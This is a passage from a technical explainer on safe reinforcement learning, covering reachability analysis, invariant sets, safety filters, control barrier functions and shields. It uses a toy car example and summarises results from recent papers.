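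$$0 = \min\left\{ g(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \frac{\partial V}{\partial x} \cdot f(x,u,w) \right\}, \qquad V(x,T) = g(x)$$

The smaller of the two terms must be zero everywhere. If the first term is zero, the value equals the current margin, so the worst moment is now. If the second is zero, the worst moment is still to come, and the value stays constant while both players play optimally. The solution usually has kinks, for example where an agent facing an obstacle should switch from swerving left to swerving right. Derivatives don't exist at a kink, so mathematicians use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

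The classical way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space, set $V = g$ at every point and apply the recursion until the values stop changing. This is the marking procedure with numbers instead of marks. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 values and one with six needs a trillion. A drone whose state has 12 variables needs $10^{24}$, which would take up four trillion terabytes at four bytes each. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used grid methods in practice only for systems with up to six variables.

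### Reaching a goal safely

A parked car avoids the wall forever, but it doesn't get anywhere. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a goal without entering an error state on the way. If $\ell(s)$ is positive inside the goal and negative outside it, the value without disturbances is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \min\left\{ \ell(s_t),\ \min_{\tau \le t} g(s_\tau) \right\}$$

The agent chooses which moment counts as its arrival, and the inner minimum is its smallest margin up to that moment. The value is positive if the agent can arrive safely.

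This definition places no condition on what happens after arrival. Suppose the goal is to be one metre from the wall. A driver at $(4,3)$ can brake, reach $(1,1)$ in two steps and then stop. The driver can also coast and reach $(1,3)$ in one step, which counts as success even though the car is certain to hit the wall next. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, derive a separate learning method for tasks in which the agent must both arrive and stay safe.

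### Learning the value from experience

Reinforcement learning replaces the grid with a neural network that learns the value from sampled transitions. An ordinary value function doesn't work here because it adds up rewards. If the car brakes from $(3,3)$, its margins are 2.5, 0.5 and $-0.5$ by the time it hits the wall. Their sum is positive even though the car crashes, so the network has to learn the minimum margin over time instead of the sum.

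But repeated updates with the minimum don't reliably converge to the right answer. Akametalu and colleagues note that any constant below the lowest possible margin also satisfies the recursion. For example, if $g(s)$ is always above $-100$ and a network predicts $-100$ for every state, the smaller of the two is always $-100$, so more training changes nothing. Grid solvers avoid this by starting from $V = g$, but a learner that keeps revising noisy estimates needs an update that converges from any starting point. An update does this if it is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor.

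Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, obtained a contraction by adding a discount factor. Without disturbances, their update is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{ g(s),\ \max_a V(s') \right\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each round reduces the largest error by at least 10%, so an initial error of 100 falls below 0.1 within 66 rounds. Apart from this formula, the agent can use an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

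The discount changes which states look safe. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value of $(3,3)$ is

$$0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 + 0.64 \times (-0.5) = 0.26$$

so this doomed state looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $-0.11$, which has the correct sign. The change comes at about 0.87. The calculation treats the trip as if it ended with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and averages the car's margin at the end. So the discount brings back some of the averaging that the minimum was supposed to remove.

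Discounting can only make a state look safer than it is, because the formula mixes the correct minimum with $g(s)$, which is never smaller. The further ahead the failure lies, the closer $\gamma$ has to be to 1.

Akametalu and colleagues had discounted the margins themselves. They noticed that shrinking a positive margin over time would make a distant safe moment look more dangerous than a near one, so they subtracted the largest possible margin before discounting and added it back afterwards. Their version can also make a doomed state look safe. With the car's margin capped at 2.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, $(3,3)$ gets a value of $+0.07$.

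### Discounts that keep the sign

Several papers from 2026 try to get a contraction without moving the boundary between safe and doomed states. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) returns to summing a running cost. The cost is negative inside the error states and zero everywhere else, so the total is negative only if the agent enters an error state. Discounting brings the total closer to zero but can't change its sign. This is the expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero, where discounting makes no difference either.

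El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the minimum and discount the margins without subtracting anything first. For the toy car, their update amounts to

$$V(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s') \right\}$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive factor never changes its sign, so the margins of doomed states stay negative. The table compares the methods on three of the car's states, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a running cost of $-1$ for a crash that ends the trip.

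| Method | $(1,2)$, doomed | $(3,3)$, doomed | $(4,3)$, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | $-0.5$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ |
| Fisac and colleagues | $-0.3$ | $0.26$ | $1.26$ |
| Running cost | $-0.8$ | $-0.64$ | $0$ |
| Discounted margin | $-0.4$ | $-0.32$ | $0$ |

Both new methods give values the correct sign, but they give every safe state a value of exactly zero if the future has no time limit. A car that has just enough room to stop gets the same value as one parked ten metres away. A neural network's predictions are never exact, and a tiny error below zero makes a safe state look doomed. Distant failures are also hard to detect. The discount El-Hajj and colleagues used in their experiments shrinks a violation five seconds away to less than 1% of its size.

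Their experiments are encouraging but small. In one, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to avoid a circular region by steering. The learned boundary between states from which the car could avoid the region and states from which it could not matched a grid solver's boundary well. In the other, the agent had to push a mass along a line to a target. The learned values closely matched the solver's, but there was no boundary to compare because the agent can eventually reach the target from anywhere. The two systems have only three and two state variables, respectively, so a grid solver could handle both. The learner also used a known model of the dynamics. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training with a neural network always converges to the right answer.

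Limiting how far ahead the agent looks is another way to drop the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains on a limited horizon, so that exact values pass backward from the end. This suits the toy car, whose backward computation is complete after two rounds. For a system that fails slowly, the horizon has to be long enough to include the failure.

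### Reachability Constrained RL

A policy that only maximises the safety value is not very useful, since the safest driver never leaves the parking space. In 2022, Yu and colleagues combined the safety value with a reward in Reachability Constrained RL, or RCRL. It learns the safety value of the agent's current policy instead of the safest one:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\ V^{\pi}(s') \right\}$$

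For a driver who never brakes, this is negative in every moving state, even at $(10,1)$, where the car could easily stop.

The agent maximises its expected return subject to $V^{\pi}(s) \ge 0$ in every starting state that isn't doomed. From a doomed starting state, it minimises its worst violation. A limit on average cost needs only one Lagrange multiplier, but RCRL has a constraint for every state, so it learns a state-dependent multiplier $\lambda(s)$. No policy can satisfy the constraint in a doomed state, and the multiplier would grow forever there, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value.

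Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) provably converges to a locally optimal policy. If the starting states cover the whole maximal safe set, any policy that meets the constraints is safe from every state in that set. A limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over starting states, and a policy can meet it while being unsafe from a few of them. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists RCRL results for states with up to 112 variables, based on readings from lidar (a laser distance sensor), which is far more variables than a grid can handle.

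RCRL assumes deterministic dynamics. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to random dynamics with a method called RESPO and found two further problems with RCRL.

Once the agent has left the safe set, RCRL minimises only the worst future violation. Suppose a self-driving car is already a metre over the edge of its lane. Its worst violation will be at least one metre, so staying there forever scores the same as returning to the lane. RESPO instead minimises the discounted sum of violations, which is smaller if the car returns. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, the best policy gets back to the safe set whenever possible, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1.

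The worst violation is also a weak training signal. If the agent improves every part of a trajectory except the worst moment, the safety value before that moment stays the same, so the agent doesn't learn that it has made progress.

For random dynamics, RESPO estimates the probability that a policy ever violates the constraint:

$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \max\left\{ \mathbb{1}(s \in \Phi),\ E\left[\phi^{\pi}(s')\right] \right\}$$

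Here $\Phi$ is the set of error states. This is the same quantity as Geibel and Wysotzki's risk. If $\phi^*(s)$ is the risk of the safest policy, $V_r^{\pi}$ the expected return and $V_c^{\pi}$ the expected discounted cost, the agent maximises

$$E\left[ (1-\phi^*(s))\, V_r^{\pi}(s) - \phi^*(s)\, V_c^{\pi}(s) \right]$$

In the deterministic case, $\phi^*$ is 0 or 1, and the agent must also keep its cost at zero from every starting state that isn't doomed. With slippery brakes, the safest policy from $(4,3)$ has a risk of 0.271, so the objective weights return by 0.729 and cost by 0.271. It therefore trades safety against reward in risky states, which a worst-case constraint wouldn't allow. Ganai and colleagues report few or no violations in experiments on systems with up to 76 state variables.

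### Later results

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines task and safety in a single value function. The agent's estimate of future reward can't exceed the safety value of its policy, so an action that leads to failure gets a low value however large its reward. The method multiplies the safety margin by a large constant so that this cap doesn't limit harmless rewards. The paper proves that, in small problems with exact value tables, a policy that is already safe stays safe as learning continues.

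They tested a neural-network version in 11 simulated environments, most of which required robots to keep below a speed limit while an opponent disturbed them. The table shows results for three of these environments, averaged over five training runs with 300 test episodes each. The safety filter in the comparison is a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe actions.

| Environment | Method | Reward | Cost |
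|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Rao and colleagues | 3,267 | 0.03 |
| | Safety filter | 1,170 | 0.00 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | Rao and colleagues | 1,783 | 0.00 |
| | Safety filter | 986 | 0.01 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,214 | 152.87 |
| Walker with speed limit | Rao and colleagues | 1,842 | 0.01 |
| | Safety filter | 547 | 0.35 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,583 | 1.56 |

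The agent's cost rounded to zero in seven of the 11 environments and never exceeded 0.03. The safety filter's cost also rounded to zero in seven, but the filter earned less reward than the agent in ten. PPO-Lagrangian's very high cost probably comes from a single bad training run, judging by the spread of its results.

These costs come from testing, after the agent has learned. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee does not hold with neural networks. The method also uses Fisac and colleagues' discount, so the safe set it learns is exact only as the discount factor approaches 1.

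In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned the safety value from recordings of extreme driving in real vehicles, so this step needed no new trial and error. Their margin combines the distance to an obstacle with a limit on skidding, since a car can swerve around an obstacle and then spin out of control. They used the learned value as a cost in a constrained MDP. In simulations and real-vehicle tests on slippery surfaces, cars reached their goal more often and kept larger safety margins than with the baseline methods. However, a limit on average cost still permits some violations, even if the cost comes from a worst-case analysis.

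Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, call a state safe if some policy keeps the risk of failure from there at or below $\alpha$. To explore safely, their agent starts with a baseline policy, and each new policy must keep the risk within $\alpha$ from every state where the previous one did. The set of states from which the agent's policy meets this limit therefore never shrinks.

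To expand the set, the agent explores with the least safe policy that still meets the limit. In a small example, it knows three squares in a row and assumes that the unvisited squares beyond them are certainly unsafe. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it can still step into the next square occasionally, as long as the calculated risk stays within 10%. After it has returned safely often enough, that square joins the set. The guarantee covers the whole learning process, but only if the agent's risk estimates are correct.

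### An estimate is not a proof

The main objection to learned reachability is that the safety guarantee holds for the exact value function, which a neural network only approximates. An error of 0.6 at $(3,3)$ is enough to make the car look safe when it is going to hit the wall. Low average error doesn't help much, since a wrong value at a single boundary state can lead to failure. Feng, Qiu and Bansal, in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, add that training networks to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is often unstable and produces poor solutions.

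The best reply is to check the network's error after training. If a learned value $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value everywhere, every state with $\hat V > \varepsilon$ is safe and every state with $\hat V < -\varepsilon$ is in the backward reachable set. The remaining states are undecided. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) derives such error bounds for networks trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

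Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for a value learned by reinforcement learning. One of their methods applies the update once more to the learned value and measures how much it changes. If it changes by at most $\rho$ in any state, the contraction property guarantees that

$$|\hat V(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

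With $\gamma = 0.95$, a change of at most 0.01 means an error of at most 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same change gives a bound of 1, which is too loose to confirm that $(4,3)$ is safe. A discount factor near 1 therefore makes the boundary learned with Fisac and colleagues' update more accurate but harder to certify.

Measuring the change only at sampled states can miss the largest change, so Solanki and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that either finds a state that breaks the bound or proves that none exists. They certified a learned value for a mass on a line, which has two state variables. In the running-cost method they use, the true value is never above zero, so a learned value within $\varepsilon$ of it is never above $\varepsilon$. The test can therefore prove that a state is doomed but not that one is safe.

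Other researchers have certified larger systems. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network, use a verifier to find states where it fails, and train it further on those states. This produced verified value functions for all nine control tasks in their benchmark. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) describes two ways to certify a learned reach-avoid set. Both can check the area around the current state while the system is running, or check comprehensively offline. The experiments include racing a real drone with 12 state variables, too many to handle with a grid.

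One can also leave the network unverified. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and have a supervisor check its proposals. The guarantee then depends on the supervisor, though a poor network still makes the agent less effective.

An SMT solver needs equations for the dynamics, and its proof applies only to those equations. If the real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones, a state can be proved safe in the model even though failure is unavoidable from it in reality. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to learn the dynamics as it goes.

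## Safety as staying inside an invariant set

Control theorists use reachability analysis to find the states that an agent has to avoid. They also look for a set of states that the agent can always stay in. If that set contains no error states, an agent that never leaves it is safe forever.

A set is invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has an action that is certain to keep the agent in the set. The set of states where the toy car has stopped in front of the wall is controlled invariant, because the driver can stay put, but it isn't invariant under a policy that always accelerates. The car's allowed set isn't controlled invariant, because every action at $(1,2)$ leads into the wall.

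According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee that a system always meets its constraints if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set.

### Room to stop

For the toy car, consider all states with

$$d > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance that the car still travels while braking, so these are the states in which it has room to stop. To show that the set is invariant under braking, we only need to look at one step. If $v \ge 1$, braking leads to $v' = v-1$ and $d' = d-(v-1)$, and therefore

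$$d' > \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - (v-1) = \frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2} = \frac{v'(v'-1)}{2}$$

If $v = 0$, braking changes nothing. The car stays in the set either way. The right-hand side is never negative, so $d$ is always positive in the set and the car never hits the wall.

This proof covers an unlimited future without simulating it. It would be just as short for a car with a top speed of 300, while the marking procedure would have to go through every state.

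### Nagumo's boundary condition

In continuous time, a trajectory can't leave a set without crossing its boundary, so it's enough to check what happens there. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out the condition in 1942, in a German-language paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) put into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern form. Let $C$ be the set where a smooth function $h(x)$ is at least 0, and suppose that the gradient of $h$ is never zero on the boundary. Then

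$$C \text{ is invariant} \iff \dot h(x) \ge 0 \text{ wherever } h(x) = 0$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes along the trajectory. At the edge of the set, the margin must not be shrinking.

A continuous version of the car shows how this works. The distance falls at the rate $v$, and the driver can change the speed at any rate $a$ between $-1$ and $1$. Full braking takes $v^2/2$ metres, so the natural margin is $h = d - v^2/2$, and

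$$\dot h = -v - va = -v(1+a)$$

This is 0 under full braking, so the set is invariant. Coasting makes it $-v$, so a car that coasts at the boundary leaves the set.

The equivalence also requires each state to have only one possible future, because Nagumo's first theorem only guarantees that some solution stays in the set. For example, the set $x \le 0$ meets the boundary condition for $\dot x = 3x^{2/3}$ because the rate of change is 0 at $x = 0$. One solution starting there stays at 0 forever, but another, $x = t^3$, leaves the set immediately. Ames and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the state changes its rate of motion by at most a proportional amount.

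Other mathematicians rediscovered the condition several times, including around 1970. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed invariant sets and their uses in control engineering.

In discrete time, a proof has to cover every state in the set, not just those on the boundary, because the state can jump over the boundary in one step. The toy car at $(5,3)$ has a metre to spare, but coasting takes it straight to $(2,3)$, where it can no longer stop in time. The proof for the braking car covers every state in its set.

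### The maximal safe set

The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because an agent in either set can take an action that keeps it there. The union of all controlled invariant sets inside the allowed set is therefore the largest one, called the maximal safe set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls it the viability kernel.

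The set $K$ that remains after removing the backward reachable set from the allowed set is the maximal safe set. It contains the allowed states from which some policy is certain to avoid the error states under every possible disturbance.

1. **Every controlled invariant set inside the allowed set lies in $K$.** An agent in such a set can keep choosing actions that hold it there. It then never enters an error state, so none of the set's members belongs to the backward reachable set.
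2. **$K$ is itself controlled invariant.** From any state in $K$, some policy is certain to avoid the error states. After its first action, the agent is in some new allowed state, and the rest of the policy still avoids the error states from there. So every state that this action could lead to is also in $K$.

Together, the two parts show that the maximal safe set equals $K$, since the first proves that it is contained in $K$ and the second that it contains $K$. For the toy car, removing the four doomed states from the 40 allowed ones leaves the 36 states in which the car has room to stop.

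The proof requires the agent to see its current state before choosing its next action. It also requires the limits on the disturbance to depend only on the current state, so a limit such as "at most one slip per trip" works only if the state records whether the brakes have already slipped.

The backward reachable set must also have no time limit. If it covers only the next step, it includes $(1,2)$ but not $(3,3)$, so the states outside it don't form a controlled invariant set.

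*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the same relationship in continuous time, assuming Lipschitz dynamics and bounded controls and disturbances.

### What a smaller set offers

The maximal safe set is often too hard to compute, but any controlled invariant set inside the allowed set gives an equally strong guarantee to an agent that starts in it. A smaller set restricts the agent more, and the states it excludes may also be safe. For example, if the designer keeps the toy car at speed 1 or below, the resulting set is controlled invariant, since even at $(1,1)$ the car can stop before the wall. However, the car then takes ten steps to go from $(10,0)$ to a stop one metre from the wall, compared with six if it can use the whole maximal safe set.

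But a designer can't simply delete states that look risky. At $(4,3)$ the only safe action is to brake, which leads to $(2,2)$. If the designer removes $(2,2)$ for being too close to the wall but keeps $(4,3)$, the agent at $(4,3)$ has no action that keeps it in the set, so the smaller set no longer guarantees safety.

The intersection of two controlled invariant sets can also fail to be controlled invariant. The set $\{(4,1), (4,0)\}$ is controlled invariant because the car can brake and stay put. So is $\{(4,1), (3,1), (3,0)\}$, where the car coasts for one step before braking. Their intersection contains only $(4,1)$, and every action leaves it. A designer who has a separate invariant set for each of two hazards therefore still has to find a single invariant set that avoids both.

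### Safety filters

A safety filter makes exploration safe by replacing any action the agent proposes that would take it out of an invariant set. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes any such filter as a set of permitted actions and a way to pick one of them when the proposed action isn't permitted. The least restrictive filter permits every action that keeps the agent in the maximal safe set. At $(6,2)$, the car can brake or coast but not accelerate, because accelerating leads to $(3,3)$, which is outside the set.

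In continuous time, engineers often let the agent act freely until it reaches the boundary and then apply the safest control. Borquez and colleagues point out that this sudden switch makes the motion jerky. The switch can also come too late, because real controllers update only at intervals. Suppose the toy car's filter intervenes only when the margin $d - 0.5 - v(v-1)/2$ is down to its smallest positive value, 0.5. It does nothing at $(6,2)$, where the margin is 4.5, so the driver can accelerate to $(3,3)$, where the filter can no longer keep the car safe.

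*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) solves this by having the filter take over earlier, in every state from which the worst possible control and disturbance could lead to a doomed state before the next update. In a simulation with updates every 0.2 seconds, a robot with the ordinary filter ran into an obstacle, while one with the earlier-acting filter avoided it. The earlier-acting filter sometimes brakes unnecessarily, as it would at $(6,2)$ if the driver only wanted to coast.

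A filter used with only one policy can misclassify some states and actions without causing harm. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe consider a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it classifies as safe. It must permit the closest action that is actually safe and block any unsafe action that is at least as close. At $(4,2)$, for example, accelerating makes a crash unavoidable. If the driver always proposes to brake there, wrongly permitting acceleration has no effect. With another driver, the same mistake could cause a crash.

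### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually. It is a safety margin $h$ that comes with a limit on how quickly the margin may shrink. In discrete time, a simple version of the rule is that each step must preserve some fixed share $q$ of the margin:

$$h(s') \ge q\, h(s)$$

At $(6,2)$, the toy car's margin is 4.5. Keeping the same speed leads to $(4,2)$, where the margin is 2.5, about 56% of what it was. A rule that the car must keep at least 70% of its margin blocks this action because it requires 3.15, while a 50% rule allows it because it requires only 2.25. The action is safe whichever rule is used, because from $(4,2)$ the car can still stop three metres from the wall.

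Braking never reduces the margin, so the driver always has at least one permitted action, whatever the percentage. The percentage only determines how cautious the driver must be. The table shows what a driver who starts at $(10,0)$ can do under each rule.

| Share of the margin to keep | Top speed | Closest distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1 m |
| 50% | 2 | 2 m |
| 70% | 1 | 3 m |
| 100% | 0 | 10 m |

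In continuous time, Ames and colleagues call $h$ a control barrier function if, in every state, some control $u$ satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often just $\gamma h$ for some positive number $\gamma$. At the boundary, this is Nagumo's condition. Further inside, the margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as the boundary gets closer. The filter applies the permitted control that is closest to the proposed one. If the control enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run the filter in real time.

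For the continuous car at $d = 6$ and $v = 2$, the margin $d - v^2/2$ is 4, and the condition becomes $a \le 2\gamma - 1$. The car may coast if $\gamma = 0.5$, but if $\gamma = 0.25$, the filter replaces coasting with half-strength braking. At the boundary, the filter requires full braking for any $\gamma$.

Ames and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz controller that obeys the barrier condition keeps the set invariant. If noise or modelling errors push the system slightly outside, the controller steers it back. Conversely, if some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set, the function $h$ that defines the set meets the barrier condition there.

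Finding $h$ is hard. The distance to the wall doesn't work by itself, because it falls at rate $v$ no matter what the driver does at that moment. Choi, Lee and colleagues say there is no general method, so engineers usually design barrier functions by hand for each application, and the resulting set is often much smaller than the maximal safe set. A function that doesn't account for the brakes' limits may also leave the filter with no permitted control.

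Neural networks can learn barrier functions, but the learned functions often violate the condition that makes them valid. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) tested a standard neural barrier function in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, using three simulated cars that had to avoid each other. The function wrongly rated situations as safe in about 28% to 31% of runs, depending on $\gamma$. Their own network, which learns from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, did so in 0.8% to 2.2%. Shrinking its safe set to allow for estimated errors eliminated these mistakes in the test, but the network then wrongly rated 7% to 16% of situations as unsafe. The correction gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

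Even a valid barrier function enforces only the constraint it was designed for. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a filter can satisfy its constraint while driving other parts of the state towards infinity, even when the system would have stayed bounded without the filter. They therefore recommend checking the rest of the system separately.

### Backup plans and shields

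A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for the invariant set. It needs a small set that is known to be invariant, a backup policy that leads there, and a model of the dynamics. For each proposed action, the filter:

1. predicts the state that the action leads to;
2. simulates the backup policy from that state for a fixed number of steps;
3. permits the action if the simulation reaches the small set without entering an error state, and otherwise uses the backup policy.

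For the toy car, the small set can be the stopped states and the backup policy can be braking. At $(6,2)$, coasting passes because the car could then brake and stop at $(3,0)$. Accelerating fails because the simulated car hits the wall. The states from which the backup policy succeeds form a controlled invariant set, since the agent can stay in the set by following that policy.

The states the filter allows depend on the length of the simulation. The car needs three steps to stop from speed 3, so with a limit of three steps the filter recovers the whole maximal safe set. With a limit of two steps, it never lets the car reach speed 3, however far away the wall is.

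If the model has a finite number of states, a computer can instead work out all the safe actions in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) calls the result a shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent overrides only unsafe actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the underlying calculation as a game against the environment, like the one in reachability analysis. The shield permits the actions that keep the agent in safe states forever.

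For the toy car, the shield is a table with 40 rows, one for each allowed state. A real robot has continuous states, so somebody has to group them into a finite model first. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that this model already exists. If the model leaves out something the robot can do, the shield can permit an unsafe action.

### Invariance and stability

Control engineers have traditionally paid more attention to stability than to safety. A system is asymptotically stable at a point if, whenever it starts near the point, it stays near it and eventually settles there. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along the trajectory. The standard example is a marble in a bowl, with its energy as the Lyapunov function.

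Stability is a stronger condition than invariance. A Lyapunov function can only decrease, so every region where it lies below some value is invariant, and the system can never move from a smaller region out into a larger one. An invariant set only has to keep the system inside its boundary, and the system can move around within it forever. Ames and colleagues therefore consider Lyapunov conditions too restrictive for safety. The 100% rule in the table above has the same problem. It makes every region above a given margin invariant, so the margin can never shrink and the car can never leave its parking space.

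Stability doesn't guarantee safety either, since a system can pass through an error state on its way to the resting point. This can happen only if one of the nested regions contains both the starting point and an error state, so engineers look for a region that lies entirely inside the allowed set.

The two ideas coincide in one useful case. For a linear system $\dot x = Ax$, *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) notes that Nagumo's condition for the ellipsoid $x^{\top}Px \le 1$ is equivalent to the matrix inequality

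$$A^{\top}P + PA \preceq 0$$

which means that $x^{\top}Px$ never increases along any trajectory. If one such ellipsoid is invariant, so are all its larger and smaller copies. Standard optimisation software can search for a suitable $P$, which makes ellipsoids a popular choice for the small invariant set that a predictive filter needs.

### A learned backup policy

The backup policy limits which actions a predictive filter permits. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, which learns this policy by reinforcement learning. PS2-RL starts with a small ellipsoid around a resting state, such as hovering for a drone, within which a simple linear controller provably keeps the system. The backup policy receives a reward of $\beta^N$ if it reaches the ellipsoid safely in $N$ steps and zero if it fails, where $\beta$ is a discount factor below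 1. It therefore learns to reach the ellipsoid as fast as it safely can. A second policy then learns the actual task with the filter in place.

The filter requires no proof about the learned backup policy because it simulates what the policy would do. A bad backup policy therefore makes the invariant set smaller but not unsafe. This is an important advantage over a learned safety value, where an error can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable.

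Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated quadrotor drone whose state has ten variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop as closely as possible without touching a three-metre ceiling, and the top of the loop was half a metre above that ceiling. The table combines ten training runs per method, with 1,000 test flights each.

| Method | Flights without a violation | Typical position error |
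|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Earlier predictive filter | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

Much of the improvement comes from the larger invariant set. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of sampled states relevant to the loop, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. The drone still needs the filter after training. When Yun and colleagues switched it off, the drone broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 flights.

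PS2-RL's learned safe set was compared with the maximal safe set on a system small enough for a grid solver, a simulated vehicle that has to stay in its lane. The vehicle's state consists of its sideways position, speed and heading. The learned set covered 98.18% of the solver's reference set. This is encouraging, but it applies only to a speed of 5 metres per second and a backup policy with three seconds to recover, whereas the filter in the driving tests allowed one second. The quadrotor has no such reference set because it has too many variables for a grid solver.

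The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so it may fail if the real drone is heavier than the modelled one. Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL only in simulation and acknowledge that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

### When the brakes can slip

Random dynamics are a problem for the definition even if the agent knows all the probabilities. If the toy car's brakes may slip every time they are used, no policy can guarantee that a moving car avoids the error states, so the maximal safe set shrinks to the ten states in which the car is standing still.

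One response is to assume a limit on the disturbance, such as at most one brake slip per trip, which lets the car drive again. But this limit is not certain to hold for real brakes, and the safety guarantee is lost if they slip twice in a trip.

The other reply is to accept a small probability of failure. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use sets with two parameters, a number of steps $N$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. A set $\Omega$ is an $(N, \epsilon)$-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from every member, some policy satisfies

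$$P(s_k \in \Omega \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, N) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

To find the largest one, we start with the allowed set, remove every state that fails the condition, and repeat until nothing changes.

With $N = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the car with slippery brakes may drive at speed 1, because even at $(1,1)$ it stops in time with probability 0.9. All faster states are removed from the set, starting with $(2,2)$, where the crash risk is 0.19. Then $(4,2)$ is removed because a slip there leads to $(2,2)$, and the remaining states with speed 2 or 3 follow one after another.

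With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the set shrinks to the stopped states again. First $(1,1)$ drops out, then $(2,1)$ because a slip leads to $(1,1)$, and so on up to $(10,1)$. A car that brakes constantly from $(10,1)$ almost never crashes, but the definition counts leaving the set as a failure even if no crash follows.

Counting only crashes avoids this. The states with a crash risk of at most 0.05 include $(2,1)$, where the risk is 0.01. But a slip from there can take the car to $(1,1)$, where the risk is 0.1, above the limit. A designer has to choose between a set that the agent probably stays in and a limit on the probability of a crash from the current state.

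Probabilistic shields are an example of the second choice. In an example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Before training, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the user sets the shield's risk threshold.

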